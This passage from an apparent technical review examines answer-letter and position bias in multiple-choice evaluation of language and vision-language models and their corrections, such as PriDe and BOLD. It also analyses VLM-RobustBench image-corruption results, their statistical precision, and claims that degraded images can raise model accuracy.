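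The method can also go wrong when the correct answers in the sample of real questions are unevenly distributed. Suppose A is right for 40% of the sampled questions and each other option for 20%. A model that has no preference and answers everything correctly will have an average distribution close to (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), and the method will treat the extra choices of A as bias. Averaging with the empty prompts halves this error, but with m at 0.80, A still loses 0.08 logits relative to the other options, which is enough to change a close answer from right to wrong.

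The benchmark spreads correct answers evenly across the letters, which limits this problem, but a small sample can still be uneven by chance. If a letter is correct for a quarter of all questions, its share in a ten per cent sample of the 350 aircraft pictures (35 pictures) will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

### PriDe and the use of rotations

An earlier method for text-only models, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), avoids both problems. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed it in a study of 20 language models on three benchmarks.

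The accuracy of llama-30B on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, depended heavily on the position of the right answer. It was 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every right answer was at A, and 41.2% when every right answer was at D.

Zheng and colleagues measured the bias as the standard deviation of a model's recall across letters. Recall for a letter is the share of questions the model gets right among those where that letter is the correct answer. They used this measure because an answer key that uses some letters more often than others can make a simple count of the model's choices look like a preference. For gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the standard deviation on MMLU was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when the labels were shuffled and 1.0 when they were removed and the model had to write out its chosen option. The letters therefore caused most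 of the bias in this model.

Position mattered more for some other models. For llama-2-70B, removing the labels increased the spread from 4.1 to 4.9 points, perhaps because its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

PriDe assumes that the probability of choosing a label is proportional to the product of two things:

P(label) ∝ prior(label) × belief(option at that label).

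The prior is the model's preference for a label and, because each label always appears in the same place, for its position. PriDe estimates it by giving the model some questions with their options in every rotation, as in circular evaluation. For each question, it averages the logarithms of each label's probabilities over the rotations. The options' content contributes equally to every label's average, so the averages differ only because of the prior. PriDe then averages the priors from these questions and divides the probabilities for every other question by the result.

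An invented example with two options shows the arithmetic. With an umbrella at A and a phone at B, the model gives A a probability of 6/7 and B 1/7, so the odds are 6 to 1 for A. With the contents swapped, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds is √(6 × 1.5) = 3, so the prior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. In the swapped order, dividing each probability by the prior for its letter gives 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for the phone and 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for the umbrella. The corrected answer is the umbrella in both orders.

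PriDe divides the model's probabilities by the prior, which is the same as subtracting the logarithm of the prior from the logits, so it can remove a preference of any size. An uneven answer key doesn't distort the prior, because the rotations put each sampled question's right answer at every label once.

The correction adds little computation. With four options and 5% of the questions in the sample, the model runs an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times per question. On ARC, a set of science questions, the correction reduced the spread of recalls by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating the options in every question and averaging the probabilities reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four runs per question.

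PriDe doesn't always help. It raised the spread for llama-2-70B on ARC from 2.3 to 5.2 points, possibly because the prior it estimated from a few questions didn't fit the rest. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could have the same problem, since its preference seems to change with difficulty and not just become more visible. A prior estimated on clear pictures might also fit corrupted ones poorly.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues cite PriDe but don't compare their method with it, so it is unknown which would work better on their questions. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) still used PriDe as a baseline for a method that retrains the model.

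### Emptying the input of video models

Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, estimated video models' preferences without rotating the options. They removed one part of the task at a time, by replacing the video with black frames, replacing the question with an empty string, or leaving the option labels with no text after them. The task then had no determinate answer, so they expected a fair model to choose each label equally often.

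Three models were tested on four sets of video questions, with the options labelled a0, a1, a2 and so on. Video-LLaVA overwhelmingly chose a1 when the options were empty, and Video-LLaMA also favoured a1 and rarely chose anything after the third option. SeViLA spread its choices much more evenly on most tests. It often chose a0 when all the options were identical, but at least part of that preference comes from its software, which takes the first option in a tie.

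The correction, called BOLD, adds up the option distributions from the three emptied versions of each question, converts the sum to probabilities with a softmax, and averages these probabilities over a sample of questions to estimate the model's prior over the options. It then subtracts the log of this prior from the log of the model's probabilities for the complete question.

The logarithm largely undoes the softmax, so this correction differs from PriDe's despite looking similar. For a single question, BOLD in effect subtracts the sum of three probabilities from each logit, so it also mixes probabilities with logits. It can change the gap between two options by up to 3 logits, a higher limit than in Atabuzzaman and colleagues' method.

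Removing part of the input doesn't always remove all the evidence, since some questions can be answered from the text alone and others have easy-option bias. These clues should roughly average out if the answer key is balanced, but if it is uneven, the method would count some of them as preferences.

Loginova and colleagues report improvements as percentages of the original values, which makes them look larger than they are in points. The largest accuracy gain, 7.94% for Video-LLaVA on the STAR dataset, is an increase of about 2.8 points, to 37.5%. The spread of its recalls fell by 30% but was still 17.5 points, so much of the bias remained. SeViLA's accuracy on STAR fell by less than 0.1 points.

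The gain on STAR comes from a version that gives the three emptied inputs different weights. Loginova and colleagues describe BOLD as unsupervised, but choosing those weights to reduce the spread of recalls requires the right answers. The main results use half of each dataset to estimate the prior. Each question in that half needs three extra runs, so the average is about 2.5 runs per question, compared with 1.15 for PriDe.

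### Other labels and newer models

Methods that need logits or probabilities are hard to use with commercial models that return only text. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, instead put an identical dash before every option, which removes the letters but still presents the options in a sequence. The model writes out its answer, and a second program finds the option closest in meaning. Across 13 text-only models, this reduced the variance in accuracy between answer orders to about a third of its original level, with a small loss of accuracy.

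The preference can also come from the prompt. Nowak and colleagues built questions from random words, so nobody could know the "right" answers, and put five solved examples before each question. Some models scored above 95% because the examples revealed where the right answer would be.

Small format changes also affect results on visual questions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven multimodal models on five datasets with 48 equivalent formats, which varied the option labels and the punctuation around them. The models' ranking often changed, even with scoring that didn't depend on option order. A bias vector estimated with one format may therefore be wrong for another.

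The vision-language models in Atabuzzaman and colleagues' study date from 2023 to early 2025. Results for newer text-only models suggest the preferences have weakened but not disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer in MMLU questions to each letter in turn and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. They kept the letters in alphabetical order, so the gap combines letter and position bias.

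| Model | Direct answer, points | Step-by-step reasoning, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, though this is clearer when the models reason first. When both answer directly, Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. In Zheng and colleagues' earlier tests, reasoning reduced gpt-3.5-turbo's spread of recalls on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. A small gap in English doesn't guarantee a small gap in other languages. On a subset of the same questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

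## Forty-nine image changes on multiple-choice tests: VLM-RobustBench

The studies of letter and position preferences mostly used clean pictures. *VLM-RobustBench*, which Saxena and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the multiple-choice format but degrades the pictures. It also reports how well each model answers without a picture, so readers can compare the accuracy lost to a corruption with the accuracy gained from having the picture.

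The March 2026 preprint of VLM-RobustBench covers 11 models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The ICML version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Its abstract repeats the preprint's two main results, that mild glass blur lowers accuracy on MMBench by about 8 points on average and that the worst changes lower it by up to 34 points. The more detailed figures below come from the preprint. Most are averages over the nine models that answered directly, excluding the two "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning first.

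### 133 versions of each picture

Saxena and colleagues took their questions from two existing benchmarks. MMBench mainly tests what a model can see in a picture. MMMU-Pro aims to test reasoning, with harder questions in subjects such as art, economics and pharmacy. To save computing time, the team used a 20% sample of each benchmark, keeping every category or subject in proportion. They report using 869 of 4,329 MMBench items and 532 of 2,658 MMMU-Pro items.

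The models answered with a letter, and each item counted separately. Since MMBench has only 3,217 questions, the 4,329 items probably include the copies with rotated answer options that MMBench uses for circular evaluation. These copies would spread the right answers more evenly over the letters, but the sample would then contain fewer than 869 different questions.

The benchmark has 42 changes with three severities each.

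| Group | Number | Example, from low to high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 5 | Gaussian blur, radius 0.5 to 2.5 pixels |
| Noise | 4 | Gaussian noise, σ from 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Weather | 5 | Fog, intensity 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Digital | 2 | JPEG, quality 80 to 20 |
| Geometric | 5 | Rotation, 5 to 30 degrees |
| Colour and tone | 10 | Darkening, to 70% and then 10% of the brightness |
| Covered areas | 3 | Blocked centre, ratio 0.1 to 0.5 |
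| Resolution and tone levels | 5 | Downsampling, to 0.75 and then 0.15 of the size |
| Added text or border | 3 | Watermark, letters of 24 to 72 pixels |

Seven more changes are either on or off: horizontal flip, vertical flip, greyscale, colour inversion, swapped colour channels and two automatic contrast adjustments. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. Each picture has its own fixed random seed, so every model receives the same noise in the same place.

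### Which changes cost the most

The table gives the average accuracy drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families at low, middle and high severity. Solarising inverts every tone brighter than a threshold.

| Change | Qwen3-VL (3 models) | InternVL3.5 (3 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
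| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Solarising | 5.5 / 5.0 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 6.7 / 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

The 34-point maximum is Molmo2-8B's drop under the strongest upsampling. Elastic distortion peaks at 28.8 points, for InternVL3.5-8B.

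Most mild changes had little effect on accuracy. Testing nine models on MMBench under 42 mild settings gave 378 combinations. Accuracy fell by one point or less in 304 of them and by more than three points in only 26. At high severity, it fell by more than three points in 171 of 378 combinations.

Darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness makes it hard for a person to look at, but it turned only 4.2% of answers from right to wrong on average, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than 4.2 points. The preprint reports a 4.0-point drop for the Qwen3-VL family. That figure must be too high, because the preprint also reports that only 3.1% of those models' answers went from right to wrong.

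Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than nearly all the other changes did at their highest severity. Inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points and mirroring the picture by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues take the result for vertical flips as a sign that models have strong expectations about which way up things are. That is plausible, but some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered picture. If a question asks which animal is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer while the answer key stays the same. Inverting the colours does the same to questions about colour. Blur and noise are meant to leave the question intact, but these changes don't always do so, and the drops would be easier to interpret without the questions about direction, writing and colour.

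The model families have different weak points. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points and InternVL3.5's by 12.4, but Qwen3-VL's by only 5.1 and Molmo2's by 5.6. The drops also varied by question type. On MMBench, scores fell most on questions about image style and questions comparing objects' attributes, with average drops of about 5.3 points. On MMMU-Pro, the largest average drops were in art (4.8 points) and music (3.9).

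### Is mild glass blur really mild?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks only weakly predicts how much it hurts a model's performance. Their main example is glass blur, which does more damage at low severity than at high. Averaged over all nine models, the drop on MMBench shrinks from about 8 points to 7 and then 6 as severity increases.

The settings suggest a simpler reason. Glass blur usually smooths a picture, swaps nearby pixels and smooths it again. The only setting listed for it is the width of the smoothing, σ, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and 1.3 pixels. If the swapping stays the same, the higher levels hide more of the disorder it creates. A Gaussian blur leaves about 64% of the strength of random differences between neighbouring pixels at σ = 0.5, 31% at σ = 0.9 and 22% at σ = 1.3. The "low" picture could then be the most scrambled of the three, in which case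 the labels would be in the wrong order for this corruption.

The strong settings aren't all strong, either. JPEG quality 20 and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 both fall between severities 1 and 2 on the ImageNet-C scale given earlier. A comparison between "mild" glass blur and "severe" JPEG compression is therefore less striking than it sounds. Darkening is a better comparison, because reducing a picture to 10% brightness is clearly a large change.

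Glass blur also did far more damage than noise in Cheng and colleagues' pilot, which matched corruptions by visual similarity. It therefore seems unusually harmful, even if the label "low" makes the result look more surprising than it is.

### What "upsample" probably does

Gemma 3 lost 32.1 points when images were upsampled. The drop is unexpected because enlarging a photograph removes nothing from it, and most models resize their input anyway. Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, which would almost completely undo a plain enlargement.

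The list of settings gives scales of 1.5, 3 and 6, with the note "interpolation". This may mean that the software enlarges the picture and then crops it to its original size. That would leave 44% of the picture at a scale of 1.5, 11% at 3 and less than 3% at 6. The average drops of 3, 16 and 31 points fit this interpretation well.

Lost detail alone is unlikely to explain this drop, even if the software blurs the picture by shrinking it and then enlarging it again. In the benchmark's separate downsampling test, reducing a picture to 15% of its size lowered Gemma's score by only 8.8 points, less than a third of the drop seen here.

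Cropping is still an inference, and checking the code would settle it. The question matters because Saxena and colleagues count upsampling as a resampling error and call such artefacts a main cause of failure. Of the 58 cases on MMBench in which a model lost more than 10 points, they attribute 38 to spatial or resampling changes, including 18 from upsampling at middle and high severity. If those pictures were cropped, the models failed because most of the scene was missing, and people would have failed too.

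### The patch-structure hypothesis

Spatial changes do more harm than changes of tone, and Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because the vision encoder has learned what patches of ordinary photographs look like. Darkening, noise and compression leave the contents of the image in place, but glass blur and elastic distortion move pixels within a patch or into the next one, so the patch vectors may no longer match what the encoder learned.

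VLM-RobustBench offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it, but some of its results fit. Glass blur did more damage when less smoothing followed the swapping, and elastic distortion became far more harmful as the warping grew from 30 to 180 on the benchmark's scale.

Other results fit less well. Colour inversion moves no pixels but lowered scores by 10.1 points, and strong solarising lowered them by 9 to 13 points in the families shown above. Strong shot noise, which also moves no pixels, lowered InternVL3.5's score more than glass blur did at any level. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees moves nearly every pixel to another patch, but rotation isn't among the five most harmful strong changes for any of the nine models on MMBench.

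The hypothesis could be narrowed to disorder within a patch. An experimenter could then test it by swapping pixels only within patches in one set of images and only across patch borders in another, or by comparing encoders that differ only in patch size. Upsampling would be a poor test until it is clear what the software does.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

The average drop is much smaller on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench (about 1.7 points versus 4.6 at high severity). Taken alone, this suggests that models withstand corruption better when they have to reason.

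The no-image baseline points to another explanation. Visual gain (VG), the clean accuracy minus that baseline, averages 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro the picture adds little to these models' scores, so there is little for a corruption to remove. Relative corruption error, RCE, takes this into account by dividing the accuracy drop by the visual gain:

RCE = (A_clean − A_corrupted) / VG.

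An RCE of 0 means the corruption did not lower the model's score. At 100%, the model scores the same with the corrupted image as with no image, and above 100% it scores worse.

Qwen3-VL-4B benefits much more from the image on MMBench than on MMMU-Pro. On MMBench it answers 88.4% of the questions correctly with the image and 40.2% without it, a visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro it scores 31.5% with the image and 24.4% without it, a gain of 7.1 points.

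| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, % | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| No-image baseline, % | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain, points | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Drop, mild glass blur, points | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| RCE, mild glass blur, % | 15 | 39 |
| Drop, strong upsampling, points | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| RCE, strong upsampling, % | 55 | 104 |

Strong upsampling lowers the model's score on MMBench by 26.3 points, but the altered images still contribute almost half as much as the clean ones did. On MMMU-Pro, the score falls by only 7.4 points, but the altered images no longer contribute anything.

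ChEF's 2023 measure of accuracy beyond random guessing makes a similar correction with a simpler baseline, the chance rate. If every MMMU-Pro question had ten options, chance would be 10%, and the 2.8 points Qwen3-VL-4B lost to mild glass blur would be 13% of its 21.5 points above chance. But the model scores 24.4% without the picture, so much of its accuracy above chance comes from the text, which glass blur can't damage. Using the measured score without the picture as the baseline accounts for this, but requires one extra run per model.

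Dividing by the visual gain has another advantage on multiple-choice tests. In the guessing model described earlier, lucky guesses shrink the accuracy drop and the visual gain by the same factor, 1 − M, which cancels in the ratio. An uneven answer key would then leave RCE unchanged. This works only if a model guesses the same way with clean pictures, corrupted pictures and no picture, and Saxena and colleagues don't report which letters the models chose.

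The preprint also ranks models on MMBench by mean corruption error, the measure from ImageNet-C, with Gemma 3 replacing AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-30B ranks best, with 62.9% of Gemma's errors. But its error rate on clean images, 9.3%, is already 63% of Gemma's 14.7%, so the measure here mostly repeats the clean scores and shows very little about the effect of corruption.

### A small drop can mean little use of the image

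The next table covers all nine direct-answer models on MMMU-Pro. The no-image scores and average drops are calculated from the published visual gains and relative errors.

| Model | Clean, % | No image, % | Visual gain, points | Mean RCE, % | Average drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | −6.8 | −0.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 23.8 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.0 | 22.2 | 10.8 | 24.2 | 2.6 |
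| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2 | 23.8 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.3 | 25.0 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0 | 26.8 | 14.2 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0 | 26.9 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 23.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 2.1 |

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B have the smallest average drops (last column), but they also gain the least accuracy from the picture, so they have the least to lose when it is changed. InternVL3.5-14B drops only slightly more on average but gains twice as much from the picture, so its small drop is better evidence of robustness.

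Relative corruption error alone doesn't show the difference, so readers also need the visual gain. A drop close to zero stays close to zero after division, and the two models with the lowest visual gain also have the lowest relative errors.

With clean pictures, the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 50.0% on MMMU-Pro and the direct version scores 35.2%. Strong upsampling lowers these scores by 23.1 and 8.9 points, to 26.9% and 26.3%, neither far above the 23.8% that the direct version scores with no picture. The reasoning model fell further because it had been getting more out of the picture, so the direct version's smaller drop is not evidence that it is more robust. Averaged over all 133 settings, the reasoning model loses 3.8 points and still scores about 46%, well ahead of the direct version's 35%.

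On MMMU-Pro, the average drop grows from −0.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 2.1 points for the 30-billion-parameter version, so the largest model appears to be the most fragile. But its visual gain is also more than twice that of the smallest, which complicates the comparison. On MMBench, where all three models depend heavily on the picture, the drop changes little with size. The preprint fits a line through each family's results, but two or three models per family are too few to establish a trend.

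*Response Wide Shut?* found that visual information often doesn't reach a model's answer, which may explain why corruption affects answers less than it affects visual features. Blurring a detail can't change the answer if the detail never influenced it. This failure to use visual information makes the model appear robust, and it also makes the model answer poorly on clean pictures.

Visual gain also has a weakness, because it counts only the questions that a model can't answer from the text. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a banana, and the options are yellow, purple, blue and pink. A model can answer correctly with or without using the picture, so the question adds nothing to the visual gain. But a model that does use the picture can still lose the point if corruption makes the picture misleading. Low visual gain therefore shows that the score depends little on the image, but it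 doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

### Answers that change in both directions

An accuracy drop also hides how many answers changed. If h is the share of questions that go from right to wrong under a corruption and k the share that go from wrong to right, then

drop = h − k.

| Severity | MMBench, h / k, % | MMMU-Pro, h / k, % |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Middle | 3.4 / 1.5 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
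| High | 6.3 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 2.8 |

At high severity, 7.3% of the MMMU-Pro answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. On MMBench, far more of the changes were from right to wrong. More frequent guessing on MMMU-Pro could explain this difference, since a wrong guess that changes can easily become right.

The preprint adds a row for the seven on/off changes as a group. It gives h as 12.3% on MMBench and describes this as more than six times the rate at low severity. But the preprint's separate figures for the seven changes average only 6.8%, hardly more than for the strong corruptions. The 12.3% figure is close to the average for vertical flip and inversion alone.

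### How precise the figures are

The samples are small enough for chance to matter. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Qwen3-VL-4B's score has a standard error of 1.1 points on MMBench (869 questions) and 2.0 points on MMMU-Pro (532 questions). Its score on another sample of the same size would typically differ by about that much from its average over many such samples.

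The published percentages suggest that the samples were smaller than stated. With 532 questions on MMMU-Pro, a model could score 31.4% (167 right) or 31.6% (168 right), but not the published 31.5%. All nine direct-answer scores on MMMU-Pro fit a sample of 324 questions. Gemma's drops on MMBench, some of which the preprint gives to two decimals, fit 853 questions but not 869. The smaller sample hardly changes the standard error on MMBench, but raises it from 2.0 to 2.6 points on MMMU-Pro. If the MMBench sample includes rotated copies of the same question, its standard error would also be higher, because the copies aren't independent.

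A drop is more precise than these numbers imply, because the model answers the same questions before and after. Only changed answers add uncertainty:

SE of the drop = √((h + k − (h − k)²) / n).

For Qwen3-VL-4B under mild glass blur on MMBench, h is 8.4% and the drop is 7.0 points, so k is 1.4%. The standard error is then about 1.0 point, so the drop is far larger than chance would produce. All nine models lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points under this corruption, which makes the finding as well supported as any in the benchmark.

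The drop from a typical mild corruption is close to its standard error or smaller. On MMBench, the average h and k at low severity give a drop of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6 for a single model. On MMMU-Pro, the drop is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9 for 532 questions or 1.1 for 324. Rankings of individual mild corruptions on MMMU-Pro are therefore mostly noise.

This also weakens the evidence that damage doesn't follow severity. Saxena and colleagues found that a model's drop in score shrank at some point as a corruption grew stronger in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. But if a corruption had no effect and its three scores varied at random without ties, this would happen in five cases out of six. The 56% rate may therefore reflect small drops and few questions more than how models process images.

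VLM-RobustBench argues that the violations can't come from sampling variance, because the corruptions use fixed seeds. Fixed seeds ensure that a repeated test uses the same corrupted pictures, but they don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. A different 20% of MMMU-Pro could put the three severities in a different order, even with the same seeds.

Qwen3-VL-4B's result on MMMU-Pro is the most striking for a single model, but also the least reliable. Its mean relative error is −6.8%, which Saxena and colleagues read as corruption improving its performance and as confirmation that it makes little use of the image. The improvement is 0.068 × 7.1, or about 0.5 points, which is between one and two questions in 324. Averaging over 133 settings doesn't make it reliable, because all 133 scores are compared with the same clean run. If the model had answered two more questions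 correctly on the clean images, the average gain would have become a small loss.

The RCE of 104% for strong upsampling is just as fragile. Saxena and colleagues describe the two settings above 100%, both for this model, as truly adversarial. But with 324 questions, the visual gain of 7.1 points is 23 questions and the drop of 7.4 points is 24. With one more correct answer on the upsampled images, the RCE would be 100%, meaning the model did as well with no image as with a corrupted one.

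The visual gain in each of these ratios is itself uncertain. Its standard error depends on how much the questions answered correctly with the image overlap with those answered correctly without it. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, with 324 questions, the standard error is between about 1.4 points if they overlap completely and 3.5 if they overlap only by chance. If it is 2.5, a true gain of 4.6 or 9.6 points would be compatible with the measured 7.1, and the 2.8-point drop under mild glass blur would be an RCE of 61% or 29%, respectively.

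## When a degraded image raises accuracy

In several corruption tests, some models scored higher on damaged pictures than on clean ones. LLaMA-Adapter-V2 gained 2.7 points under Gaussian noise in Verma and colleagues' study, and a gain for Qwen3-VL-4B in VLM-RobustBench amounted to one or two questions. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that such gains are more than chance. They use the term "visual-quality paradox" for the effect in which a picture that looks worse to a person can be better for a model.

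### Gains and losses by task

Xing and colleagues corrupted images with Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog. Their introduction mentions 13 datasets, but the results cover five benchmarks. MathVista has mathematical questions about figures, MMMU has college exam questions, ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions in school subjects, and TextVQA tests reading text in images. MME is scored in points, with separate scores for perception and cognition, rather than as a percentage.

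The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five corruptions and calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | +1.1 | +1.5 | −4.6 |
| MMMU | +0.2 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| ScienceQA, questions with pictures | −0.3 | +0.4 | −3.2 |
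| TextVQA | −3.1 | −7.0 | −14.0 |

The largest gain was on MathVista, where fog raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 26.5% to 30.7%. Noise raised it to 29.8% and snow to 28.7%, but both kinds of blur lowered it slightly. LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.8 to 1.5 points on MathVista under every corruption.

On TextVQA, which tests reading, all three models lost accuracy under all five corruptions. Defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 77.9% to 54.2%. This model, the most accurate of the three, didn't gain on any benchmark under any corruption; at best its score stayed the same, on MathVista under fog. The gains therefore appear mainly in the two older models, on tests where they do poorly or where the image may matter little.

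Xing and colleagues don't state which severity produced the main results, so it is unclear whether the gains come from mild or strong corruption. Some of the additional results look wrong. They tested two of Microsoft's Phi models on MathVista and MMMU, and the scores under fog match the clean scores exactly in every category. A fog effect should change at least a few answers. Perhaps the software never added it, or someone copied the clean scores into the fog row.

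### Cleaning the picture first

If models don't need images that look good to people, restoring images for human viewers may not help. Xing and colleagues tested this by running the corrupted images through several restoration programs before giving them to the models.

On TextVQA, the effect of restoring blurred images depended on the restoration program. Motion blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 16.5 points, to 61.4%. NAFNet, a network trained to remove blur and noise, raised it to 70.3%. SUPIR, which uses an image generator to fill in missing detail, lowered it further, to 38.3%. This might be because a generator can add sharp letters that weren't in the original image.

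Other restoration results are hard to believe. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0% on ScienceQA's picture questions after every restoration, although guessing would get some right. LLaVA-1.5 scored the same 31.0% on MMMU after the standard restoration of each of the five corruptions. These scores suggest a fault in the processing, so the TextVQA results are better evidence that restoration can fail.

### Does corruption sharpen attention?

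Xing and colleagues suggest that corruption can suppress irrelevant detail and direct a model towards the important part of an image. To look for this effect, they measured relative attention, which estimates how much more each region contributes to the answer than to a general description of the image.

They first combine the answer's attention to the visual tokens with those tokens' attention to regions of the picture. This gives a map A(x, v) for question x and picture v. They then make a second map for the instruction x′, "Write a general description of the image", and divide:

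relative attention = A(x, v) / A(x′, v).

The division removes regions that attract attention whatever the question is. The entropy of the resulting map measures how widely the attention is spread. If aᵢ is region i's share of the attention, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ.

Four regions with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39. If one region has 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy is 0.94.

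When Xing and colleagues corrupted the images in ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5's attention entropy generally fell, and it fell further at higher severities. They conclude that the model focuses more on the regions that matter. But entropy measures only how concentrated attention is, and it may be concentrated on the wrong regions. Accuracy also doesn't follow entropy closely. It rose slightly under noise and the two blurs but fell by more than a point under snow and fog.

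The second piece of evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into word probabilities as if each layer were the last. Xing and colleagues applied it to a question about a germinating plant. At the picture's 50th visual token, the final layer gave "plants" for the noisy picture and irrelevant words for the clean one. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens per picture, so one of them could easily look better under noise by chance. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens doesn't directly measure visual understanding.

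### Tuning the picture for each question

Xing and colleagues also propose Visual-Quality Test-Time Tuning (VQ-TTT), a way to give each model the image quality that suits it. VQ-TTT adjusts the image and a small part of the vision encoder while the model is in use, without using the correct answers.

The first component mixes the picture v with a blurred copy of itself:

v′ = (1 + b)v − b(v ∗ K).

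Here v ∗ K is the picture after a Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ. The method learns both b and σ. A positive b sharpens the picture, a negative b blurs it, and b = 0 leaves it unchanged. For a pixel with brightness 0.60 and blurred value 0.50, b = 0.5 changes the brightness to 0.65 and b = −0.5 changes it to 0.55.

The earlier formula for Gaussian blur shows what this does to patterns of different sizes. A pattern with f waves per pixel has its contrast multiplied by

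1 + b(1 − exp(−2π²σ²f²)).

With σ = 2 pixels and b = 0.5, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels becomes about 35% stronger, and one that repeats every 32 pixels only 3 or 4% stronger. A single number therefore controls how much fine detail the encoder receives.

The second component is LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a network whose original parameters stay fixed. Xing and colleagues add them to the first two layers of the vision encoder, about 100,000 parameters in all. For each input, the procedure then runs as follows:

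1. The model processes the adjusted picture and the question, and gives a probability p(y) to each possible output y.
2. The software calculates the entropy of those probabilities, L = −Σ p(y) log p(y).
3. It changes b, σ and the LoRA parameters in the direction that lowers L.
4. The model answers with the new settings.

Lower entropy means the model is more confident, whether or not it is right. If the model gives a phone 60% and an umbrella 40%, the entropy is 0.67. Raising the phone to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33, which counts as an improvement even if the picture shows an umbrella. A model that favours the phone because it is option A could therefore become more biased. Xing and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

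The table gives the scores before and after tuning. The MME scores are points, and the others are percentages.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 23.3 → 24.4 | 26.5 → 27.5 |
| MMMU | 28.7 → 31.4 | 34.2 → 34.4 |
| ScienceQA, with pictures | 64.9 → 65.4 | 71.3 → 71.9 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.7 | 63.8 → 63.9 |
| MME perception | 1,500 → 1,512 | 1,494 → 1,504 |
| MME cognition | 316 → 308 | 324 → 319 |

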